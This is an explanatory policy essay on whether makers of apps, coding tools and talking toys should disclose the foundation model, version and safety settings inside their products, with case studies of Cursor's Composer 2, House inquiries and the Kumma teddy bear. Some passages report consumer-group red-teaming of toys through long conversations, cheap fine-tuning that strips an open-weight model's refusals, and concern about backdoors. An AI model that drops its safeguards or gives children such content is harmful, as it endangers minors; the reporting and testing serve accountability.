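# Disclosing which foundation model sits inside a consumer product

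## What a declaration would say, and who would read it

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and many products reuse. Tutoring apps, voice assistants, customer-service chats and talking toys run on such models, and the seller often did not train the model in its product. It either rents access over the internet or uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Buyers usually have no easy way to find out which model a product uses. The policy question is whether product makers should have to declare the model, its version and the safety settings around it, and whether that declaration should go to the public, to customers or to a regulator.

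Voluntary disclosure is patchy. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching. The makers of 14 acknowledged in their privacy policies that they pass user data to outside AI providers, but only five of those named a provider. The other nine used phrases such as "AI services". Disclosure may be even rarer in American schools. In *Why Schools Need to Ask Which AI Model Powers Their EdTech Tools*, Toczauer reports that Angela Chen, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford, reviewed 50 AI tools for schools and found that the makers of four in five had never disclosed their model. Toczauer does not describe how Chen picked the tools or where she looked, so the figure is rough.

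### From the screen down

Suppose a small company sells a homework-help app called Fernleaf. A pupil photographs a worksheet on fractions, and a cartoon owl explains where she went wrong. The product maker is the company that built the app, drew the owl and charges for subscriptions.

Fernleaf adds some instructions to the pupil's question and sends it to a host, the company whose computers run the model that writes the explanation. The host might be Amazon, which rents out models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. The model might come from Anthropic, which would then be the model developer. Fernleaf could also have gone to Anthropic directly, in which case the host and developer would be the same company, and the parent paying for the app would still see the same owl.

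Fernleaf could instead download an open-weight model (the base model), train it further on a few hundred thousand marked homework answers, and name the result Fernleaf Tutor. This further training is called fine-tuning. Fernleaf could then say, fairly truthfully, that it runs its own model, although another company did most of the training. The names "Fernleaf" and "Fernleaf Tutor" are marketing choices, and a buyer can't infer the host, the developer or the base model from either.

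People who write inventories of AI components already separate these layers. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes separate entries for the organisation that supplied a model, the organisation that originally created it, and the earlier models it derives from. These correspond fairly well to host, developer and base model.

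Rosebud, a journaling app in the mental-health study, mixes model developers and hosts in its privacy policy, which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. OpenAI and Anthropic develop models, while Groq mainly hosts other companies' open-weight models on its own chips. Georgiou and colleagues also observed the app downloading a file that listed the models it used in production. The list included Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, a company the policy does not mention. Perhaps Groq was running Gemma, and Rosebud had named the host but not the developer. The researchers could not tell, because Rosebud's own servers send the requests to the models, and monitoring a phone's traffic shows only the app's exchanges with those servers.

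An assistant built on a foundation model can also be built into another company's product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists Samsung, LG, BMW, Bose and Sonos among the companies whose products now include Alexa+, Amazon's assistant. A driver talking to a BMW may be using Alexa+, which may in turn be using Anthropic's model.

### The model and its version

If Fernleaf rents an unmodified model, declaring it is simple enough. If it has fine-tuned one, an outsider would learn almost nothing from the new model's name alone, and naming only the base model would leave out training that may have changed how the app treats children. A useful entry would need both names and some description of the fine-tuning. Friedman and Leiserson want a model's ancestry recorded so that people can trace a newly found flaw to the models that inherited it, but they concede that ancestry is hard to document once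 someone has retrained a model heavily or merged several into one. They also warn against relying on names, since organisations reuse and abbreviate them.

The version of a model is harder to declare. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version, while an alias is a name that points to whichever version the developer currently serves. A product maker can build on either, and the name does not always show which. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, but "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same form, is a fixed snapshot. The same snapshot also has different identifiers on different hosts, so two product makers may honestly declare it under different names.

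The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI's *Changelog* records changes to the model behind "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products, but if Fernleaf had used "chat-latest", it could have printed that name on its website in June and the page would have stayed accurate through all four changes without an edit. Google Cloud also offers aliases for its Gemini models that move automatically to each new stable version.

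Declaring a snapshot fixes that but creates another problem, because developers retire old models. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a notice that the snapshot "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" will shut down on 10 December 2026, and asks whether the alias "gpt-5-mini" will shut down too. A parent reading a label is even less likely to know than a paying customer who already uses the model.

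A model's behaviour can change even when its snapshot is fixed. Anthropic keeps a model's parameters constant under a given identifier but reserves the right to change the system around it, including the safety classifiers (smaller models that screen messages) and how the system picks each next word. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault that had weakened image understanding in two models released three days earlier, without changing their names. Such a change matters to an app that reads photographed worksheets, but no version number would have shown it.

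Some products use more than one model. Fernleaf might send sums to a small, cheap model, essays to a larger one, and anything that sounds like distress to a model its staff trust more. The component that chooses the model is called a router. AWS sells one that predicts how well each of several models would answer a request, then forwards the request accordingly. ChatGPT has used a router for some time. Fortune (2025) reported that "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was a set of models behind a router, and Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that sensitive conversations may switch to another model message by message. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a setting that lets some administrators at customer organisations send harder questions to a smaller model.

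People close to a product can disagree about how much it uses each model. Amazon announced in February 2025 that Alexa+ would match each request to the best of several models, including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Within days, *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI* (2025), a CNBC report carried by NBC Miami, cited two unnamed people who said Claude was handling the vast majority of customers' questions. Amazon called this false and said Nova had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks. Both sides agreed that Alexa+ used both models, so a declaration listing "Nova, Claude" would have been correct but would not have settled the dispute. If a product routes requests among models, its declaration has to be either a list of every model that might answer, ideally with the rule for choosing among them, or a record of which model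 answered each message. The record is needed to establish which model told a particular child a particular thing.

### The safety configuration

The remaining item is the safety configuration, meaning the instructions, filters, thresholds and access limits that a product maker or host sets around a model. In Fernleaf's case it would include the system prompt, the standing text sent to the model before the pupil's question ("you are a patient owl; do not write the essay for the child"). It would also include filters on what the pupil types and what the model returns, and the scores at which those filters block a message or alert an adult. Other settings include age checks, caps on session length, the list of tools the model may use (a calculator, say, but no web search), and how much its answers vary. Fernleaf controls some of this, and the host or developer controls the rest and may change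 it without telling Fernleaf. Toczauer points out that a vendor may have added protections, removed some or kept the defaults, and an outsider cannot tell which. Friedman and Leiserson leave guardrails off their starting list of things to record because nobody has yet agreed how far a list of guardrails should extend or how to describe them so that customers understand. Actual incidents show most clearly how far these settings can shape a harm.

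### Four readers

A parent choosing an app wants to know whose AI will talk to her child, whether the child's words go to another company, and whether anyone independent has reviewed the app. She doesn't need a snapshot date. The model's name may help her indirectly. Toczauer reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, grades ChatGPT-5 as high risk for minors and Claude as moderate, and a parent who knows which model Fernleaf runs on can look up its grade. But the grade applies to the model, and Fernleaf's own filters could make the app more or less safe than the model.

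A school district buying 20,000 licences has more leverage and more questions. The USC Rossier School of Education's list of questions for sellers of school AI includes which foundation model the system relies on and why the seller chose it. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, uses its *Vendor Generative AI General Questionnaire* (2025) to ask its own suppliers for copies of any model card, which sets out a model's intended uses, test results and limits. After signing, the district mainly needs to hear about changes, because it approved the app as it behaved on the day of the review. Prince George's County Public Schools (PGCPS) in Maryland requires vendors to name the outside companies that do their AI processing and to send notice within 60 days of releasing a new version of a product with AI in it. That notice requirement may not apply if an alias starts pointing to a different model and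 Fernleaf has not otherwise updated the app.

Regulators and auditors look across many products at once. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model, a regulator wants to know which apps contain it, so the declarations have to use the same identifiers. An auditor also needs a way to check that a declaration is true. Friedman and Leiserson suggest a cryptographic reference, a fingerprint computed from the model file that changes if the file does. Fernleaf could compute one for a model it had downloaded, but it never holds the file for a rented model and would have to take the developer's or host's word. Friedman and Leiserson also want product makers to record anything they don't know as a "known unknown" instead of leaving it blank.

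An investigator needs to know what a product was running when something went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information needed to investigate incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Most of the list also fits a tutoring app. Ezell and colleagues would put the exact model and system version in every incident report, so that investigators can group incidents caused by the same system and try to rerun the event. They would have companies keep fuller logs, system prompts, filter outputs and a history of changes, but hand them over only if asked, since much of that material is private or commercially sensitive. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving agents, a full description of an agent routinely includes its functions and permissions, and may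 also include the versions of its tools and its supply-chain dependencies. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic, as of 2025, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer where it detected a breach of its rules. If a parent complains in the sixth week after an incident, the developer may have deleted its copy, and the inquiry then depends on whatever Fernleaf kept.

### Three channels

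Fernleaf could publish a label on the app-store page or its website. Competitors and people who want to break the app could read it too, so companies tend to keep such disclosures short. Khan Academy, a nonprofit tutoring service, publishes a list of the companies that process its users' data. For "AI-Enabled Features", it lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft (for OpenAI's models), OpenAI and OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to many models. This is more than most of the mental-health apps disclose, but the list doesn't identify the models, their versions or the features that use them.

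Fernleaf could instead put the details in a file and share it only with a district that has signed a non-disclosure agreement or a regulator legally bound to keep it private. The file can hold the system prompt and the filter thresholds, which few companies would print on a label, but parents do not see it. In Toczauer's article, Chen objects to restricting access to the model's name in this way and wants the name made public.

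The lightest arrangement is for Fernleaf to keep good records and answer when someone asks. The question can be narrow. Friedman and Leiserson cite a 2023 US law under which government contractors must certify that they use no hardware components from three particular Chinese companies, so a contractor has to know its parts but not publish them. Consumers can ask too. Turley, in the statement that Willison quotes, promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model is active if they asked. But people have to know there is something to ask, and then trust the reply. Friedman and Leiserson treat internal records as a place to start, but argue that they will not be enough in the long run because the aim is to put the information in users' hands.

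### The case for a duty and the case against

Supporters of a disclosure duty argue that a district cannot check an app against its model's published tests without knowing which model the app uses. They add that investigators need exact versions to connect one family's complaint about Fernleaf with another's about a different app on the same model, and that people should be able to choose what their children talk to. Chen thinks that naming the model requires "nothing but candor" from a vendor.

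Opponents answer that a small company like Fernleaf is selling its choice of model, its fine-tuning and above all its prompts and filters, and that publishing these would let rivals copy them. They worry that an exact description helps attackers, who can practise on the same model before trying the app. They also point to the expense of keeping records current when components change every few weeks. Friedman and Leiserson, who favour disclosure, warn that requiring it before anyone has agreed on the contents would raise costs and slow adoption. Many opponents also doubt that consumers would read a label or care about it. Amazon's spokesperson, disputing the report about Claude and Alexa+, told CNBC that "from a customer perspective this doesn't matter", because both models were excellent.

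## Cursor's Composer 2 and the US plan to make companies name Chinese models

Programmers pay $20 a month or more to use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Its maker, the San Francisco company Anysphere, sells access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which now sell competing coding tools. Anysphere has also developed its own cheaper series of models, called Composer, and released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the price as $0.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Opus 4.6 scored 58.2.

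Cursor's launch announcement attributed Composer 2 to "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning", as the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) later noted in a letter to the company. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks. A careful reader could tell that Cursor had started from an existing model, but not which one.

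### Reading the identifier

Within hours a developer who posts on X as "fynnso" found the string "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in Cursor's API traffic, the messages that pass between the app and the servers behind it. (The Decoder credits employees of Kimi's developer with the discovery, but the committees credit an independent developer, and so did customers on Cursor's forum at the time.)

Most of the string is easy to decode. "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, with a "p" for the decimal point. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had released this open-weight model in January. "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning. "0317" is probably 17 March, two days before the launch, and "fast" fits the faster, more expensive variant of Composer 2 that Cursor had made the default. "s515" is less clear, but it may be the training step at which Cursor saved the copy it released.

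This declares the model and its version fairly well. It names the base model and one kind of further training, and it seems to include a date. It leaves out the continued pretraining and the whole safety configuration.

The discovery also depended on luck. If Cursor had called the model "c2-prod" internally, the developer would have learned nothing from the traffic. Researchers can sometimes identify a model from its answers alone, but that takes far more work than reading a name.

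### What Cursor and Moonshot said

Cursor confirmed the base model within about two days. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computing power on the model as Moonshot had. The Decoder instead reports the figure as a quarter of the *pretraining*, but eWeek's version is more plausible because much of Cursor's work was reinforcement learning. Either way, the figure comes from the company itself, and Robinson gave it while answering criticism.

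In a statement on 20 March, quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation". Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a host that also offers reinforcement learning on its servers, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to do better with the next model. He didn't explain the omission. The Decoder guessed that naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor could not build a frontier model of its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. That guess is reasonable, since Cursor was then discussing a funding round at a valuation of around $50 billion, but nobody has published evidence of what its executives were thinking.

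Cursor released its next model, Composer 2.5, in May. By then it had published a paper on how it trained Composer 2, and the base model was no longer a secret. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes Composer 2.5 as based on Kimi K2.5. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. Cursor trained it the same way as Composer 2 but used 25 times as many synthetic (computer-generated) tasks. It did not disclose its extra training data or the model that generated the tasks.

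Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 would therefore have the same entry under "base model", although Cursor trained the second much more intensively and it presumably behaves differently. A declaration that lists only base models would also omit the undisclosed task-writing model, which helped shape Composer 2.5 but was not its base.

### The licence clause

Moonshot publishes Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets people do almost anything with software as long as they keep a short copyright notice. Moonshot added an attribution clause, which a customer quoted in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The clause covers commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof". If such a product has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its maker must "prominently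 display" the name Kimi K2.5 on the user interface.

Cursor had over a million daily users, so it was almost certainly far below the user threshold. It was very likely above the revenue threshold of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, since a $50 billion valuation would be more than 200 times that annual figure.

The customer wanted to know why, in that case, Cursor had not displayed the name. Cursor may have had no duty to do so if Moonshot's agreement with Fireworks left out the attribution clause, since a company that owns a model can license it to different people on different terms. But Moonshot said only that the partnership was authorised, not whether it had waived the clause. Without the contract, an outsider can't tell whether Cursor broke the licence. The House committees later asked Anysphere for its communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about licensing.

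The clause is close to what supporters of public disclosure want, since it would put the model's name on the user's screen. But it is a weak consumer protection. Moonshot wrote it to get credit for its work, and only Moonshot can enforce it. A user who wanted to know about Kimi has no claim under the licence, and Moonshot can waive the clause in a contract the user never sees.

### Is Composer 2 still Kimi?

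If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor supplied most of the computing power used to build Composer 2, so it is debatable whether the model should still be called Kimi.

One answer is that Composer 2 is a new model. Robinson pointed out that its benchmark results differ from those of plain Kimi K2.5. Sanger said Cursor had trained it only on code, and that it would not be able to write poems or help with taxes. Someone who looked up Kimi's published test results would learn little about how Composer 2 behaves, and might be misled. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, has made a similar argument about its use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A spokesperson said Thomson Reuters had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality.

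The other answer is that Composer 2 is Kimi with more training. Cursor started from Moonshot's parameters and adjusted them, so anything Moonshot's training put there remains unless Cursor's training happened to remove it. That could include useful knowledge, a political slant or a security flaw. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a joint November report that companies can adapt and rename a model and pass it into other products, "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". The licence clause also fits this answer, since it covers derivative works and sets no amount of retraining that would end the obligation.

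Both answers are partly right. Saying that a retrained model "carries" the original's behaviour is too strong in general, because retraining is meant to change behaviour and often does. But nobody can currently inspect a trillion parameters and confirm that a particular inherited trait is gone. A buyer who wants to know how well the product writes code should look at tests of Composer 2. Someone who has just found a flaw in Kimi K2.5 needs a list of every model built on it, including Composer 2, even if Composer 2 later turns out to be unaffected.

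Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, which is a problem for any compromise that counts a model as new once its maker has done, say, half of the total training. The committees wrote that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post about the report, puts the cost at about $4,400 of further training, which cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. A compute threshold would treat Composer 2 as a new model and the stripped version as the same one, even though stripping the safeguards is surely the bigger change for safety.

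### The House letters

On 29 April, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the two House committees, announced a joint investigation and published letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. Airbnb had built a customer-service agent on Qwen, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called "fast and cheap". The letter to Airbnb, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), called reliance on Chinese AI "not a neutral commercial decision but a national security choice".

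The chairmen had several reasons for concern. American developers had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models' abilities by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. Federal testing had found that leading Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions far more often than comparable American ones. A coding tool can also read a customer's source code, including the parts that control security. The chairmen asked whether Anysphere checked its base models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger, but did not claim to have found one in Kimi K2.5.

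They asked Anysphere for all communications about "whether and when to disclose the model's provenance" to users, customers, investors or regulators. They also asked what the company was doing to tell users, at the time of processing, the identity and country of origin of every model that processes their data. Such a notice would work even for a product that routes requests to different models, and it would cover American models as well as Chinese ones. But they only asked about this in a letter, which did not require Anysphere to notify users.

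The chairmen's third letter, of 31 July, went to the delivery company DoorDash. One of its founders had said publicly that an internal code-review system sent harder work to an American model and easier work to Kimi K2.6. In this letter the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) asked for an inventory of every Chinese model that DoorDash had used or evaluated since January 2025. For each one they wanted:

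- the developer, model, checkpoint (a saved copy from a particular point in training) and version
- any material modification, including quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to make a model cheaper to run
- the host, and where DoorDash had obtained the model
- a cryptographic hash or other identifier for the files, where one existed
- the date and purpose of first use, and whether the model was still in use

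This is nearly a full technical declaration, except that it leaves out system prompts and filters. It would be just as useful for an American model, but the chairmen asked only about Chinese ones.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the joint report, says DoorDash told investigators it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace, and said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb reported that its customised versions of Qwen handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarised about 250,000 support cases and calls. So at least some large companies can list their models when a congressional committee asks, though a small company may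 find it harder. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, since the models are free to download, so a check of invoices would not have found them.

The joint report, released on 20 November, contains 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models behind a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The first two could in principle apply to models from any country.

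### The plan for website notices

Two days before that report, Reuters described a narrower idea in a story that AsiaOne carries in full as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration or would become a formal rule.

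The sources said the administration wanted to discourage companies from using Chinese models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters described the approach as "name and shame". Congress has also considered a bill, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), that would promote American open-source models and have the government publicise the risks of using Chinese ones.

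Airbnb replied that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". It said it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all open-source, and runs them only through approved American service providers that keep data separate and protected. Moolenaar welcomed the plan, calling disclosure "an important step in managing the potential risks". He argued risks remain even when an American company runs a Chinese model on its own computers. China's embassy in Washington said it opposed politicising trade and technology.

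Airbnb and Moolenaar are talking about different risks. Airbnb's answer is about where customers' data goes, and the committees largely agree with it there. They accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China. Moolenaar's argument is stronger when applied to the model's behaviour, because a model that tends to write insecure code would do so wherever the server is. This is a more serious worry for a coding tool like Cursor than for an agent that helps people rebook a holiday.

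### An origin notice and a neutral declaration

A neutral declaration would require the makers of every product to answer the same questions. The administration's plan would require a notice only for Chinese models. Fernleaf, the imaginary homework app, would have to post a notice if it ran on Qwen, but not if it ran on a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A parent who saw no notice could not tell which of those companies' models her child was using, or whether Fernleaf ran on a Chinese model and its maker had ignored the rule.

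For the Qwen version, she would learn the model's country of origin and perhaps its name. Reuters' description of the plan does not mention versions, retraining or filters. A company-wide notice could also leave unclear which product it covers. Airbnb's Qwen agent talks to customers and DoorDash's code-review system does not, yet both companies could truthfully post the same sentence.

If the government intends a notice to embarrass a company, the company has a reason to argue that it doesn't need one. It could say that retraining made its model no longer Chinese. The Reuters story doesn't cover how the plan would treat retrained models. A neutral rule would weaken this incentive because every company would have to declare something. Even so, a company in Cursor's position might still prefer to hide that its "own" model was mostly someone else's design.

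The narrower notice is defensible. It is short enough for people to read, costs little to prepare, and reveals almost nothing a competitor could use. It also tells a hospital or defence contractor that has decided to avoid Chinese models what it needs to know. But as a general way to disclose what is inside a product, it leaves out most products and most of the details.

### Would H.R. 8094 have caught Composer 2?

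A bill before the House takes the neutral approach, with no provisions that depend on a model's nationality. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Mike Lawler introduced H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, on 26 March 2026, a week after the Composer 2 launch. The timing is a coincidence, since the text carries a print date of 19 March. The sponsors cite consumer trust, accountability and biased or mistaken answers as reasons for the bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026).

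The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, to write disclosure rules for large foundation models. Providers would have to publish information on training data, intended uses, known risks, version and release date, test results and computing power. Subsection (d) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) applies when a covered company's model derives from or builds upon another covered company's model. The provider would have to make its own disclosures about any significant retraining and, if the base model complies with the rules, link to that model's disclosure page. This is a sensible way to handle the "same model" problem, because readers get the base model's disclosures and an account of what changed.

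For Cursor to have owed its users a link to a page about Kimi, several conditions would have had to hold.

For the bill to apply, Composer 2 would have to be a foundation model, which the bill defines as a model trained on "broad data" and designed for "generality of output". Cursor could quote Sanger, who said the company trained the model only on code and that it can't write poems. The FTC could reply that Moonshot had trained the same parameters on much more than code. Applying the definition therefore raises the question again of whether Composer 2 is still Kimi.

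**Composer 2 would have to meet one of the bill's four thresholds.** The first is more than 10 million monthly users, and Cursor had about a million daily users. The second is 10 million monthly downloads, which does not apply because customers use Composer 2 inside Cursor rather than downloading it.

The third is more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per active parameter per token. With 32 billion active parameters, that is about 1.9 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so reaching 10²⁶ would take around 520 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had done a quarter of that work, its share would be 130 trillion tokens, more than the tens of trillions that developers of large open-weight models usually report using. The estimate is rough, especially for reinforcement learning, but Composer 2 was probably well under the limit. The bill also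 seems to count only the computing that a company did itself, which would exclude Moonshot's share.

The remaining threshold, which isn't numerical, covers models that perform highly, or could easily be modified to perform highly, at tasks posing a significant risk to security, consumer protection or public safety, among other things. The FTC could argue that a model this good at writing software is also good at attacking it. This is the most likely way the bill would cover Composer 2, but it depends on how the agency interprets vague wording.

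**Cursor would have to link to a disclosure page only if Kimi K2.5 is also covered by the bill and complies with it.** The bill exempts any "fully open-source model" but does not define the term. If publishing the parameters is enough, Kimi is exempt, and nobody has to create a page for Cursor to link to. If "fully" also requires public training data, or a licence without special conditions, Kimi is probably not exempt. The duty to publish the page might then fall on Moonshot, if the FTC has jurisdiction over a Beijing company that gives its model away, or on Fireworks, as an American company that provides use of the model. If neither published it, the base model would not be in compliance and Cursor would not have to link to it, so the clause works worst for the base models the public knows least about.

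If Composer 2 was covered, Cursor would still have had to make its own disclosures, including a summary of training data and "an overview of past edits" to the model. The FTC could write rules that make companies name the base model in these disclosures, but H.R. 8094 does not require it to. A company might try to comply by writing only "a base model", the phrase Cursor used at launch. The bill's wording alone probably would not have forced Cursor to name Kimi. Adding one sentence that requires every covered provider to name its base model, even if that model is exempt, could fix this.

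The bill's effect on ordinary consumer apps is also unclear. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, summarises it as a duty on developers of certain large models, but the text covers anyone who "provides use of or services from" a qualifying model, and it counts the model's users across other companies' products. Read literally, that could include Fernleaf if it rents a popular model from OpenAI. Subsection (d) applies to foundation models that build on another model through an API, which is how apps usually rent one, but an owl persona created with a system prompt probably isn't a foundation model.

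The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and Alston Privacy thinks it unlikely to pass unchanged. Cursor replaced Composer 2 after about two months, but the bill would give the FTC a year to write the rules, which would take effect 90 days later. Even if Congress had enacted the bill the day it was introduced, the rules would not have taken effect until June 2027.

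## Two incidents: a talking toy bear and a ChatGPT update

The dispute over Composer 2 was about where a model came from. People also need a declaration to find the fault when a product misbehaves. The fault was in different places in two incidents from 2025. In the first, a toymaker put a widely used model into a teddy bear with poor safeguards. In the second, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT and had to reverse the change within days.

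### The bear

Kumma is a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy, a company based in Singapore. It has a speaker and a microphone zipped inside, and it sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and reads the answer aloud. Murray, Cross and colleagues (*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, 2025) tested it for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. They also tested a stuffed rocket from Curio and a wheeled robot called Miko 3. A fourth toy they bought couldn't stay online long enough to test.

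The testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion, both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges, all three toys usually dodged questions about sex, drugs and violence, although Kumma tended to answer a little before changing the subject. Kumma also told the testers where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. The long conversations went much worse. Once a tester raised a sexual topic, the bear explained it in detail and then brought up others the tester had not mentioned.

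The testers were adults, and some pressed the bear hard. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions, but they were surprised at how readily the bear's answers escalated. They present these answers as a sample, because the toys often gave different answers to the same question.

The testers found failures in Kumma with models from two developers. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and that model produced the sexual conversations and the advice about household objects. Owners could choose another model on a web page, and the testers got the most detailed answer about how to light a match after switching the bear to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

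Press reports soon disagreed about which model was involved. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore attributed the advice about knives and pills to Mistral, although PIRG had recorded it under GPT-4o. Harding (2025) wrote in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that the bear used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. If reporters disagree about the model in a well-documented case, people who compile incident records from news stories will probably name the wrong model fairly often.

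A day after PIRG published its findings, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies on protecting minors. FoloToy stopped selling the bear. The company's marketing director, Hugo Wu, promised an audit of "model safety alignment, content-filtering systems, data-protection processes, and child-interaction safeguards", according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. The fault could plausibly have been in any of these, and FoloToy has not said publicly which.

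### Which model did the bear return with?

FoloToy finished its review in a week and put Kumma back on sale in late November. Landymore found that the web page where owners pick a model offered GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which OpenAI had released that month, even though OpenAI had only just cut FoloToy off. Neither company answered when he asked whether OpenAI had restored access, and he could not establish which model the bear used by default. A few days later the news agency AFP, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025), reported that according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both accounts could be true if Coze was passing requests on to an OpenAI model, but nobody has confirmed that.

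PIRG tested the bear again in December, and Harding reports that it no longer explained sexual kinks or how to light matches. FoloToy credited stronger content moderation and new safety rules. Landymore thought most of the change came from replacing GPT-4o. FoloToy seems to have changed the model and the filters in the same week. If so, it is impossible to tell from the bear's better behaviour alone which one had been at fault.

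Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, describes a later PIRG report from March 2026. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy may have been advertising falsely, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Landymore also suggests that it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which need no account, though the label "GPT-5.1" would still be inaccurate.

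Alilo, a company in Shenzhen, advertises a talking bunny for children aged three and up and says it runs on GPT-4o mini. PIRG found that the bunny, like the bear, would discuss sexual topics. OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no activity from the company's domain. OpenAI was still investigating. Alilo might be buying access through an intermediary, or the claim on its product page might be wrong.

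PIRG's March report counted more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Landymore adds at least five whose sellers claim they use Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors. The Gemini figure, at least, relies on sellers' claims, and it seems unwise to take these at face value after Kumma and the Alilo bunny.

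Model developers may not know either. When PIRG's researchers signed up for developer access, only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for minors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, said that if she were a model developer, she would at least want a list of everyone planning to make a product for children. If OpenAI had such a list, it could have answered Harding's question about Alilo immediately.

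### What FoloToy could have declared

FoloToy was more open about its model than the makers of the other two toys. Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity only in its privacy policy, in a list of companies that might receive a child's data. Neither Miko 3's packaging nor its product page named a model. Yet FoloToy's bear, Kumma, gave the worst answers of the three, so naming the model did not protect anyone. Facts about what FoloToy had built around the model were more useful.

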